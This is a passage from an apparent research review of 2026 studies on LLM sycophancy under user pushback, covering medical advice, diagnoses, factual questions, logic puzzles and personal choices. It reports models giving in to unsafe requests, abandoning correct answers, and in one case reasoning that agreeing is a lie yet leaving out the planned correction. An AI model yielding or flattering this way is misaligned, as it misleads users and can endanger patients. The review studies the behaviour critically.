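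A model can also give in by agreeing to do something. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in the role of an emergency department doctor, with a simulated patient who wanted care that guidelines advise against. The patient wanted a CT scan for an ordinary migraine, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or opioids for a recent back strain. The prompt included the relevant guideline and an instruction to be empathetic. The patient, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, pressed the request over ten exchanges with one of five tactics, such as fear or a supposed study.

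Each of the 19 models went through 75 encounters, for a total of 1,425. Three of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, also served as judges and decided by majority vote whether the doctor had agreed to the request. Their verdicts nearly always matched those of two physicians on a sample of 95, and leaving out Gemini's votes barely changed the results. Models agreed to 44.0% of requests for scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids.

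Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist more when the harm is immediate and well known. Addiction and overdose are widely discussed, whereas the harms of an unnecessary scan, such as radiation and needless follow-up tests, are delayed and spread out. This would fit rules for topics narrower than medicine. GPT-5 seems to be an example, since it never agreed to requests for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of requests for scans.

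GPT-5 may simply have learned to be strict about prescribing, which would explain its results just as well, since opioids and antibiotics are both prescriptions and a scan is not. It refused unneeded antibiotics every time, although much of their harm is also delayed and diffuse because it comes through bacterial resistance. Other models don't show this pattern. GPT-5 mini agreed to opioids more often (56%) than to scans (52%) or antibiotics (32%), and Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to everything.

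Some types of pressure also suited one request better than another. When the patient expressed fear, models agreed to 50.5% of scan requests and 22.1% of opioid requests, a gap of 28 points. When the patient cited a study, the gap was about seven points. A scan can settle a fear of a brain tumour, but opioids do nothing for a fear about the cause of back pain. Because the experiment used one patient per request, it can't separate the visibility of the harm from these other differences. Peng and colleagues say their data don't show what causes the ordering.

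### Patients who keep pressing

A better test of the visible-harm idea is whether models hold firm when the user may need urgent care. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a user defends an unsafe belief. The conversations are split equally among medication, self-care at home, and resistance to seeking care for worrying symptoms. The user states the belief in the first message. In the next three, the user cites their own experience, then that of friends and family, then outside material such as articles or videos. In the fifth, the user demands agreement.

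Joy and Farhan ran the conversations on 20 models, 18 of them open-weight, with four system prompts. A Qwen model labelled each of the 240,000 answers as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. Two human annotators checked its labels on 100 conversations from one model, and agreement averaged 92.5%.

Across all turns, 50.5% of answers agreed with the unsafe belief, 29.2% kept to the safe advice and 20.3% were ambiguous. Agreement with the unsafe belief rose from 5.9% on the first turn to 58.5% after the appeal to personal experience and 75.7% by the last turn. In 86.8% of conversations, the model agreed at least once. Many models moved back and forth, and in about 18% of conversations they agreed on the second turn, stopped on the third and agreed again on the last two.

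The ambiguous answers are easy to mistake for resistance. On the third turn, the share of safe answers fell from 20% to about 15%, even though unsafe agreement also fell, from 58.5% to 39.0%. The other 46.3% of answers on that turn were ambiguous. Most of these were vague or failed to reject the belief clearly, and a user who wants to wait out chest pain could easily read one as permission.

Counting ambiguous answers as firm would also distort comparisons between models. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the unsafe belief about equally often, in 34.7% and 34.9% of answers. But GPT-OSS-120B gave clearly safe advice in 47.7% of answers and Llama in 29.0%, because more of Llama's answers were ambiguous.

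The results by type of conversation count against the visible-harm idea. Models did worst on worrying symptoms, agreeing at least once in 91.0% of those conversations, compared with 82.1% for medication. Every symptom case called for medical care, and the topics included signs of severe allergic reactions and of stroke, which does immediate harm if untreated. A rule against supplying risky drugs could still explain the somewhat better results on medication, though models that agreed at least once in four out of five of those conversations weren't following such a rule very reliably.

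### Diagnoses and yes-or-no answers

The form of the answer may matter as much as the medical topic. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 897 case reports that called for a diagnosis and 1,000 PubMedQA questions that called for "yes", "no" or "maybe". The user pushed back four times, with messages ranging from mild confusion to open scepticism about AI. The model o4-mini wrote these messages and judged whether the answer had changed.

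Eight of the ten models kept far more of their diagnoses than of their yes-or-no answers to the research questions. GPT-5 kept 83.3% of its diagnoses through all four challenges but only 17.4% of its yes-or-no answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept about the same low share of each (16.1% of diagnoses and 15.5% of yes-or-no answers), and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept a smaller share of its diagnoses (4.7%) than of its yes-or-no answers (14.3%).

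Kim and colleagues infer from this that models are easier to sway on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. They suggest that a model can defend a diagnosis by elaborating on it, whereas a one-word answer gives it little to elaborate on. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. A diagnosis counted as changed only if the new one contradicted or opposed the old one, so a model could add doubts without being marked as changing its answer. On the research questions, moving from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a change. The research questions also weren't especially easy for the models, whose initial accuracy on them ranged from 40% to 75%.

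Kim and colleagues treated any change of answer as sycophantic, even if the first answer was wrong. When they separated right first answers from wrong ones on PubMedQA, most models dropped the right ones more often. GPT-5 dropped 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. Some models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it. If many of the wrong answers were "maybe", the models may have kept them because a hedge is hard to contradict.

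A later experiment varied how wrong the user was. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases and had a simulated patient insist on a diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations when it was false but close to the right one, and in 23.2% on average across close, unrelated and invented diseases. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the close alternative in 10.7% of conversations and never adopted an invented disease. Gemma 3 27B adopted the invented disease half the time.

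Even when the patient named no disease and only expressed mild doubt, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. They were less likely to drop diagnoses that they had rated at the highest confidence, as the knowledge explanation predicts, but the effect was limited. After the same mild doubt, models dropped between 26.7% (MedGemma, a version of Gemma with medical training) and 93.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) of these top-rated diagnoses.

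### Knowing the answer and keeping it

A model can have extensive medical knowledge and still change its answers easily under pressure. The Med-Stress test in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* used 800 exam and research questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly. It then put nine models through three turns of pressure and scored each model only on the questions it had initially answered correctly.

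GPT-4o began with 97.9% of its answers right and kept 41.5% of those. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, began with 82.0% right and kept 80.4% of those. Llama 3.1 8B began with 68.3% right and kept 1.6%. Starting accuracy is thus a poor guide to which of two models will be firmer. This counts against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, although accuracy doesn't measure how narrowly a model may have favored a correct answer.

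How often GPT-4o gave up a right answer depended heavily on the kind of pressure. It gave up 16.2% of its right answers when the user only asked it to check again, 58.1% when the user presented the wrong answer as the safer choice, 63.1% when the user offered a plausible but false physiological argument, and 96.2% when the user spoke as a chief of medicine. These results don't point to a special weakness for appeals to caution, which a cautious safety rule would produce. GPT-4o yielded to the "safer choice" far more often than to a request to check again, but slightly less often than to the false argument.

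Reasoning helped some models and not others. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was much firmer in Med-Stress than DeepSeek-V3.2. But *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often used their reasoning to justify an authority's wrong suggestion. Medical training helped more consistently. In Manoranjan and colleagues' comparison, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a close alternative, while the Gemma model it was built on did so in 79.2%. The comparison can't show whether the extra training improved MedGemma's knowledge or its resistance to pressure.

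Med-Stress also trained a model to resist pressure. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of a stronger model keeping correct medical answers under pressure raised the share of right answers it kept from 1.6% to 99.8%. Training on only the stronger model's first answers raised that share to just 6.4%. But when the pressure-trained model was wrong and received valid clinical evidence, it corrected itself only 59.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a model trained with the method from DuET-PD.

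### Why the rates differ so widely

The table sets the seven experiments side by side. The rates don't all measure the same thing.

| Study | What the model could give up | Pressure | How often it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues | A correct medical fact | One challenge | 7.0% of right answers |
| Persona study | A correct treatment | Challenge from one of nine personas | 7.1% of responses |
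| Manoranjan and colleagues | Its leading diagnosis | Three turns | 23.2% adopted the user's; 42.7% changed in some way |
| Peng and colleagues | Its refusal of unneeded care | Ten exchanges | 36.4% of encounters |
| Joy and Farhan | Safe advice | Four turns after the first message | 50.5% of answers; 86.8% of conversations |
| *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* | A correct exam or research answer | Three turns | 8% to 98% of right answers, by model |
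| Kim and colleagues | Any diagnosis or one-word answer | Four turns | 6% to 95% of diagnoses; 50% to 92% of one-word answers |

**Model generation** is not a reliable guide to firmness, although newer models tend to be firmer within a single study. The persona study, *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* (Hazare, Goel and colleagues, 2026), tested five leading models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 200 invented cases. The overall concession rate was 7.1%, almost the same as Ping and colleagues found in older and weaker open models. It ranged from 2.4% to 15.3% by model and from 1.7% to 19.3% by persona, with medical students getting the most concessions. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still occasionally gave in to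 pressure about patient records.

What the model concedes matters more. Four models appear in both Peng and colleagues' experiment and Kim and colleagues' experiment. The percentages below show how often each model held its position.

| Model | Refused unneeded care | Kept its diagnosis | Kept its one-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0 | 16.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 17.4 |
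| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.0 | 94.2 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 91.9 | 35.4 |

Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the firmest at refusing care and by far the weakest at keeping a diagnosis. The two Gemini models show the reverse. Some of this difference comes from the set-up, because Peng and colleagues put the guideline in the prompt, while Kim and colleagues ran Claude without extended reasoning and limited its replies to 300 tokens. Even so, it would be hard to say which of these models is firmest in medicine overall.

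Models give in more often when users keep objecting, though the first objection often has most of the effect. In MedPRESS, unsafe agreement rose by 53 points on the second turn and by 17 more over the next three turns. Manoranjan and colleagues also found that most changes of diagnosis came after the first pushback.

Scoring can affect the results as much as any of these factors. MedPRESS counts an answer as unsafe if it supports the user's unsafe belief, even if it also contains good warnings. Ping and colleagues' judge allowed a softer tone and added caveats as long as the answer kept the correct claim. GPT-OSS-120B gave in to 0.4% of challenges in their experiment but agreed with an unsafe belief at least once in 78.3% of MedPRESS conversations. The tasks and the number of turns also differed, and MedPRESS ran the model with low reasoning effort.

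Studies that count every changed answer may also mistake ordinary instability for sycophancy. Manoranjan and colleagues included a patient who asked a neutral follow-up question without disagreeing, and GPT-5.6 Luna still dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated at the highest confidence.

### Is medicine one protected domain?

Differences in susceptibility within medicine are at least as large as many of the differences between subjects that researchers have tried to explain. In Ping and colleagues' data, models' susceptibility varies by 15 points across types of medical question, about twice the spread that Kasneci and Kasneci found between school subjects. The same models under the same pressure could therefore appear susceptible in medicine if tested with questions about prevalence, but resistant if tested with general descriptions of diseases.

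Models also don't hold firmer when the stakes are higher. They gave up answers about treatment more often than general descriptions of diseases, and in MedPRESS they were least reliable when users wanted to ignore worrying symptoms. If developers did train models to hold firm on medicine in general, the training left gaps where safety seems to matter most. Med-Stress shows that training models directly to resist pressure can make their resistance much more even, at least against the kinds of pressure in the training examples.

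Safety tuning may still have taught models narrower rules. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics, as it would if it had learned a rule about prescribing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to follow clinical guidelines without learning to defend its own diagnoses. Researchers looking for the effects of safety tuning should therefore test particular kinds of claims and requests instead of averaging results across medicine.

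Safety training might still make every medical answer slightly firmer, even though firmness also varies from question to question. None of the seven experiments could detect a general effect like this, because none included non-medical questions for comparison.

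## Experiments that separate topic from how easily a claim can be checked

A model may flip less often on medical questions than on geography questions because it favoured the right medical answers more strongly to begin with, or because the user's pressure moved it less. Only the second reason would mean that it resists pressure better in medicine, and a flip rate can't show which one applies. Several experiments from 2026 either measure how sure the model was before the pressure or vary how much work it takes to check the user's claim.

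### Two routes to the same flip rate

De Marez and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. Let P(true) be the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, and P(false) the probability that it gives to the wrong answer the user will push. The truth margin, measured with a neutral prompt, is

S₀ = log P(true) − log P(false)

Pressure then moves the margin some distance D towards the false answer. This distance is the model's manipulation sensitivity, and the model flips if

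D > S₀

Two invented cases show why this matters.

| | Truth margin | Shift under pressure | Margin left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, medicine | 4 | 3 | 1 | Holds |
| Case 1, geography | 2 | 3 | −1 | Flips |
| Case 2, medicine | 3 | 1 | 2 | Holds |
| Case 2, geography | 3 | 4 | −1 | Flips |

In case 1, pressure has the same effect on both subjects, and the model flips on geography only because it was less sure of that answer. In case 2, the model was equally sure of its answers in both subjects (a margin of 3 means it rated the true answer about 20 times as likely as the false one), so its resistance depends on the topic. Counting only flips would give the same result in both cases.

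The formula doesn't explain where a margin comes from. A wide one could come from pretraining on thousands of pages about warfarin or from a developer's fine-tuning on medical questions. Case 1 therefore rules out a special resistance to pressure in medicine, but the model may still have had special training in the subject.

De Marez and colleagues measured both quantities in 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt offered a true answer and a plausible false one. They kept a question only if the model favoured the true answer under a neutral prompt and produced it in at least one of 20 free-form attempts. They tested eight kinds of message that endorsed the false answer and five controls that added social context, such as the user being a professor, without endorsing an answer. The controls flipped fewer than 1% of answers. An expert's endorsement flipped 55%,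 a random person's 46%, and the user's own opinion between 17% and 47%, depending on how sure the user claimed to be.

They then compared pretrained models with the instruction-tuned chat models built from them. Tuning cut the flip rate on identical items from 23.3% to 16.3%, almost entirely by widening truth margins. Tuned models give more extreme probabilities in general, so they divided each model's figures by the spread of its own margins. On that scale, tuning widened the truth margin by 1.10 standard deviations but improved resistance to pressure by only 0.15, an amount that could easily be zero.

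The benefit also depended on model size. Under the most damaging kind of pressure, the tuned version was firmer in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among tuned models, larger ones had wider margins and moved less under pressure. Larger pretrained models had wider margins too, but pressure moved them slightly more, so their flip rate hardly changed with size.

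Although the study doesn't compare topics, it suggests how safety tuning might make a model firm on medicine without teaching it anything about users who object. If tuning mostly makes models surer of their answers, extra medical data would make a model surer of medical facts, and it would then hold to them under more pressure. That would be a form of the knowledge explanation, even though the developer added the data out of worry about medical harm.

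### Comparing questions of similar certainty

A researcher without access to a model's probabilities can estimate its certainty by asking the same question many times. Guo and colleagues asked six open-weight models each question 100 times, and asked GPT-5.4 50 times. They then computed the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and 2 if it spreads its answers evenly over four options. Finally, the user suggested a new wrong option, and the model could keep its answer or switch. The table shows how often the seven models switched on average, in per cent.

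| Questions | Certain (H = 0) | Uncertain (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 |

Uncertainty raised the average in all four sets, as the knowledge explanation predicts. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics, the rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2%. Models also behaved much more consistently across subjects when they were uncertain. Diagnosis and economics differ by only two points in the right-hand column.

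The left-hand column is a problem for safety tuning because, among answers that the models gave every time, they abandoned medical ones most often. Guo and colleagues call this "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to preference training. If they are right, the training made models more compliant on medicine than on economics, the opposite of what developers worried about medical harm would have wanted.

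But the certain answers may not have been equally certain. A model with a truth margin of 7 and one with a margin of 14 would usually both give the same answer 100 times out of 100, although the second could withstand twice the pressure. H = 0 also doesn't mean the answer was right, because a model that repeats one mistake 100 times counts as certain. Guo and colleagues counted every switch, whether or not the first answer was correct. The wrong options may also have been more believable in medicine, and in a follow-up, GPT-5.4 switched more readily to plausible suggestions than to random ones. Medicine wasn't always the weaker subject for GPT-5.4, which abandoned 9.8% of its certain answers on treatment and 13.9% on business.

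*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) reports a much larger comparison that matched questions by difficulty. It covered 14 open-weight models and 42,608 factual questions that could be answered in a word or phrase. The researchers sorted the questions into nine topics and four levels of difficulty, based on how many of three reference models answered correctly. The user's opinion came in the same message as the question, so this was not pushback in the strict sense. For six of the topics, the table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong when the user suggested a wrong one.

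| Topic | All questions | Hardest level | Easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 12.9 | 41.5 | 9.1 |
| Geography | 14.9 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Science and technology | 15.5 | 47.2 | 10.9 |
| People and biography | 23.6 | 48.4 | 15.7 |
| Arts and entertainment | 24.6 | 47.3 | 15.5 |
| Sports | 25.6 | 47.2 | 13.1 |

Overall, models lost about twice as many right answers on sports as on history, partly because the sports questions were harder. Among questions at the same difficulty level, these six topics differ by at most 6 to 11 points, depending on the level. Moving from the hardest to the easiest level changes every topic by more than 30 points. Difficulty therefore matters several times as much as topic, though topic has some effect of its own.

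Safety training doesn't seem to explain the remaining differences, since nobody has an obvious reason to protect history more carefully than sport. Seo and colleagues suggest that models hold facts about particular people, works and events less firmly. If so, models should change those answers more easily whether the user's suggestion is right or wrong, whereas a rule against endorsing falsehoods should block only wrong suggestions. Their data support this explanation. When models were wrong and the user offered the right answer, they accepted it in 60.9% of cases about people but only 43.8% about history. The four difficulty levels are also coarse, so sports questions may still be more obscure than history questions at the same level. The question set had no separate medical topic, so it can't show whether models would be unusually firm on medical questions of matched difficulty.

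### Facts to recall and answers to compute

The knowledge explanation covers both how well a model knows an answer and whether it can check the user's claim. An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) suggests that being able to check the claim matters even when the model starts out right. Most of the paper's tests concern pressure from groups of AI models, but in this one a single user insists aggressively on a wrong answer. The paper uses only questions on which the model gave the correct option a probability above 70%, or above 80% in some sets.

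| Questions | Number | Yielded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science theory | 32 | 78.1 |
| Calculation-heavy science and mathematics | 200 | 65.5 |
| Humanities | 400 | 44.0 |
| Philosophy | 50 | 38.0 |
| Conceptual physics | 50 | 38.0 |
| Biology | 100 | 34.0 |

Whether a model holds firm depends more on the kind of answer than on the subject. Models respond to pushback on conceptual physics much as they do on philosophy, and on calculation-heavy questions much as they do on computer science. Kumarappan and Mujoo explain that a model can compare a false claim about a fact with the fact it has stored, but must redo several steps to check a computed answer.

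This seems to contradict SycEval, where models were far firmer on algebra than on medical advice, and PARROT, where they were firmest on elementary mathematics. The likely reason is that Llama could not work through the problems before answering, because its prompt ended with the opening words of an answer and the next token had to be a letter. Models may be firm on mathematics only when they can redo the working before they reply. Elementary sums also take far fewer steps than college computer science problems.

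These results call for some caution because they come from one small model and the smallest set has 32 questions. "Yielded" is also a stand-in for the printed answer. It means that the model's internal state under pressure was closer to the states that normally go with the wrong answer than to those that go with the right one.

The difference between domains also depended on who applied the pressure. When three other AI models argued for the wrong answer and the prompt stressed their agreement, Llama yielded on 74.5% of science questions and 75.8% of humanities questions. A study that used only that kind of pressure would have found no effect of domain.

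One result in the same paper could be an example of case 2. Averaged over several kinds of pressure, the model was most vulnerable on philosophy (80.7%) and least vulnerable on government and politics (66.6%), out of four humanities categories. Yet before any pressure, its internal states separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all four. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the model really is easier to manipulate on philosophy. Four categories are thin evidence, though, and against a single user the model was slightly firmer on philosophy than on the humanities as a whole.

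### Counting the clues

The broadest experiment of this kind, by Yang and colleagues, included logic puzzles to vary how hard a claim was to check while keeping the subject fixed. They tested eight models from eight developers on 200 items, with extended reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the model first answered the bare question. The user then pushed the same answer three times, in fixed and increasingly direct wording. In one of the 13 conditions, the user only repeated the claim. In the other 12, each push opened with either a statement of feeling or a bad argument, such as invented expertise or months already spent acting on the claim.

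Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled every reply, and the main analysis uses only the labels they agreed on. At least two of three human annotators gave the same label in 118 of 120 sampled cases. The adoption rate is the share of conversations in which the tested model's last reply endorsed the answer the user pushed for, excluding conversations in which the model had given that answer before any pressure.

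For a puzzle with a set of clues C, the verification cost of a pushed answer a is the size of the smallest group of clues that rules it out:

cost(a) = min |S|, where S is part of C and S contradicts a

One puzzle has three houses and five clues, one of which is that the Swede's colour is white. If the user insists that it is red, that clue alone is enough to refute the claim. If the user insists that the Dane owns the dog, the model has to combine four clues to rule it out.

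Each of the 12 puzzles appeared twice with the same clue list, once with a shallow question (cost 1) and once with a deep one (cost 4, 8, 12 or 16). Subject matter and length therefore could not explain a difference in results. The table gives the results for the puzzles and the other item types. The figure for linear equations comes from adding up the counts for each model.

| Kind of item | What checking takes | Adoption, all models (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
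|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | Recalling one fact | 1.3 | 0.0 to 3.6 |
| Shallow puzzles | One clue | 6.4 | 0.0 to 20.0 |
| Linear equations | Substituting into one equation | 6.4 | 0.0 to 15.0 |
| Deep puzzles | 4 to 16 clues | 29.7 | 10.5 to 57.8 |
| Unknowable quantities | Impossible | 8.0 | 0.0 to 35.6 |
| Contested policy | Impossible | 13.1 | 0.4 to 51.4 |
| Personal choices | Impossible | 77.0 | 38.6 to 99.5 |

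Answers about simple facts, such as the boiling point of water, held up under all 13 kinds of pressure. Developers have no special reason to protect most of these facts, so if topic rules alone explained firmness, we would expect many more concessions. The result fits both a general disposition and the knowledge explanation.

The puzzle results support the knowledge explanation. All eight models adopted the wrong answer more often on the deep question than on its shallow partner, by 7 to 43 points. The adoption rate reached 48.0% when refuting the answer took 12 or 16 clues. The rate jumped at different depths for different models. GLM-5.2's rate rose from 13.2% at four clues to 66.7% at eight, while Claude Sonnet 5's stayed near zero up to eight clues and reached 29.7% at twelve.

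Deep questions are usually also harder to answer, so the puzzles alone don't show whether the difficulty of checking or of solving matters more. The linear equations help separate the two. Solving a system with eight unknowns takes a lot of work, but substituting the user's numbers into almost any one of the equations exposes the error. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of these systems at the start, yet its last reply adopted the user's solution in only 1.2% of conversations. In 27.6% of conversations, it endorsed that solution at some point and later withdrew the endorsement, so having an easy check available protected it only partly. The low adoption rate also doesn't mean that the model was right, because it may have kept a wrong solution of its own.

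### Mostly deference

Yang and colleagues separated flips from deference by looking at the model's first answers to the same item in the other 12 conditions. They counted an item as one the model could solve if at least 80% of those answers were right, and as one it couldn't if at most 20% were. On deep puzzles, models yielded in 3.5% of conversations about items they could solve (11 of 310) and 35.5% of conversations about items they couldn't (114 of 321), so most of the yielding on these puzzles was deference.

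On items that models usually got wrong, they gave up a correct first answer (38.6% of conversations) about as often as an incorrect one (34.7%). Most of the cross-domain studies counted an answer as known if the model got it right once, so their flip rates on hard subjects must include some lucky guesses that the model then gave up. This would make models look more sycophantic on those subjects than they are.

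If models defer because they can't check a claim, they should stop deferring when given time to work out the puzzle. Yang and colleagues reran two of the models with maximum reasoning. The share of deep puzzles solved at the start rose from 69.9% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 24.4% to 98.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Adoption on deep puzzles fell to zero for both, from 19.2% for Claude and 12.5% for GPT. Part of Claude's drop is an artefact, because some of its longest attempts ran out of tokens and were left out of the analysis. In conversations observed under both settings, its adoption fell by 7.8 percentage points.

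This result is hard to explain by topic rules, because reasoning longer ended the concessions without adding a rule about logic puzzles. The result fits the knowledge explanation best, but it is also compatible with a general disposition to honesty in a model that can only be honest about what it has worked out.

### Where no answer can be checked

The user's claim can't be checked at all in the last three rows of the table, and the models differed widely there. Yang and colleagues argue that only training can keep a model from agreeing with the user in these cases. They expect a guardrail against inventing figures to apply to unknowable quantities, such as the exact number of stars in a little-studied galaxy, and a neutrality guardrail to apply to policy. They see no guardrail for personal choices, such as whether to end the day with a warm bath or a slow walk.

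The differences between models are the experiment's best evidence for topic rules. Gemini 3 Flash asserted the user's invented figure in 35.6% of conversations but endorsed the user's policy position in only 2.3%. Qwen3.5 asserted the figure in 0% and endorsed the position in 21.4%. If models differed only in how firmly they resist users in general, one of these two would have been firmer on both. Instead, each developer seems to have trained one rule more thoroughly than the other.

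A more general trait may still contribute. Grok 4.3 had the lowest adoption rate on simple facts, deep puzzles, policy and personal choices. The models' rankings agreed moderately across tasks, with a coefficient of 0.53, where 1 means identical rankings. This could reflect a general disposition, but stubbornness would produce the same pattern, and the experiment included no valid corrections to distinguish the two.

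Yang and colleagues had no access to the developers' training data, so they inferred the guardrail for each kind of question from what such models are normally trained to do. This avoids the circularity of inferring guardrails from the same firm answers they are meant to explain, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's model, which endorsed the user's policy position in 51.4% of conversations, had a weak rule on neutrality or none.

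Half of the items in the sensitive domain of mental health were clinical facts, such as the number of the US crisis line, and half were personal choices about self-care or relationships. Twelve of the clinical facts had a single definite answer. These are included in the 1.3% for simple facts, and no model exceeded 5.8% on them. The other 13 were exam questions or asked for a range, and the published counts imply that models adopted the wrong answer in at most 6% of those conversations. The rate for personal choices was 77.0%. If developers had made models resistant throughout mental health, the two halves should have had more similar rates. Like the spread among medical questions, this gap suggests that "medicine" is too broad a category for describing the effects of training.

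It is weaker evidence about narrow safety rules, because agreeing that a bath sounds better than a walk harms nobody, and a sensible rule would allow it. Some choices had more at stake, such as whether to mute a draining friend or speak to them openly, but both options were always reasonable. The models could still recognise danger. They offered crisis resources in 303 conversations, though in 53 of those they also endorsed the user's choice. Real conversations about personal matters are a better test of whether the models also approve of bad choices.

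Extended reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models endorsed personal choices, where there is no fact to verify by thinking longer. Claude Sonnet 5's endorsements fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's barely changed, from 91.0% to 89.6%.

### How much each factor explains

To compare the factors, Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the conversations from all eight language models and measured how much the fit worsened when they removed each factor and its interactions. They measured fit with McFadden's R², which is 0 for a regression that predicts the same rate for every conversation and was 0.523 for the full regression. R² fell by 0.485 when they removed the kind of item, by 0.139 when they removed the language model, and by 0.009 when they removed the type of pressure.

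The first figure, 0.485, can't separate the knowledge explanation from topic rules, because "kind of item" combines how hard a claim is to check with guardrails. The figure also depends on the mix of items. Personal choices made up an eighth of the benchmark but over half of all the adoptions, so without them there would have been less difference between kinds of item to explain.

The tiny figure for type of pressure also needs careful interpretation. Plain repetition produced 15.0% adoption, slightly more than bad arguments (12.9%) or emotional messages (13.2%), and 84% of all final adoptions began with the first push. But De Marez and colleagues found that an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, compared with 21% for a majority's. Seo and colleagues found that the user's claimed expertise had little effect, while the phrase "we think" had a large one. The wording of pressure seems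 to matter more for small open-weight models answering in a word or a letter than for recent large ones writing full replies.

### Longer and less scripted conversations

Yang and colleagues' conversations were short and in English. The user followed a fixed script and stopped after three tries, whereas in a real argument the user can respond to what the model has just said and keep going. The models also ran without a system prompt, which deployed assistants usually have.

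In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 played a mistaken user for up to 25 turns, adapting each challenge to the tested model's last reply. Half of the 200 questions contained a false factual assumption, for example that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The other half asked for advice that took a stereotype for granted. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the false belief or the stereotype as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of questions on which models had collapsed by turns 5 and 25.

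| Model | False facts: turn 5 | False facts: turn 25 | Stereotypes: turn 5 | Stereotypes: turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

Each model's figure for false facts includes two to eight questions that the model got wrong at the start. Even so, the figures are far from the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found for simple facts. Claude Sonnet 5, which is in both experiments, conceded a simple fact in its last reply in only 0.5% of Yang and colleagues' conversations.

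Adaptive pressure explains part of this. With a fixed script of four follow-ups, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false facts by turn 5, compared with 50% when the user adapted. But 20% is still high, so the questions must matter too. How a traffic light detects a car takes more explaining than the boiling point of water, so a persistent user has more to dispute. Tang and colleagues also scored more strictly in one respect. They stopped a conversation at the first collapse, while Yang and colleagues looked only at the last reply, by which time some models had recovered.

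All four models were firmer on stereotypes than on facts. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training, because developers penalise models for endorsing stereotypes but don't similarly train them to defend a fact against a persistent user. This favours topic rules. But as with the safety and knowledge questions in DuET-PD, which show a similar gap, the two sets differ in more than training. Every model gave an acceptable first answer to all the stereotype questions. Claims about a whole group are also easy to check, because one counterexample is enough to refute them. And a model could give bad advice without its reply counting as a "collapse". One reply that told a traveller to act as if everyone in the country were out to get them scored only 1 on a firmness scale from 0 to 4, but it didn't count as a collapse.

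Tang and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning at the moment of collapse, where the models reveal it. On false facts, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapses and half of Claude Sonnet 5's. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek held out until turn 12. In its reasoning, it then described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out. That looks like a flip rather than deference, and neither the knowledge explanation nor a strong disposition to honesty predicts it.

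The two experiments may capture different stages of an argument, with deference causing most early concessions on hard questions and flips becoming common only after many rounds. But the model could also have read the correct answer in earlier turns, so the answer's presence in the reasoning doesn't prove that the model could have reached it alone. Tang and colleagues didn't test this by asking each question repeatedly without pressure.

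## Records of real conversations and tests on personal advice

People also ask chatbots questions with no answer to look up, such as whether to apologise to a sister or leave a partner. A model can't abandon a known fact in these cases, but it can still tell users what they want to hear. Yang and colleagues found that models endorsed users' personal choices in 77% of conversations. Both options in their test were always reasonable, but real users may be considering a bad one.

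### Approving of what the user did

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreeing with a user's claim from affirming the user's conduct. In its example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that the user did nothing wrong. The reply contradicts the claim, so a test that counts only agreement with claims would score the model as firm, even though it told the user what they were hoping to hear.

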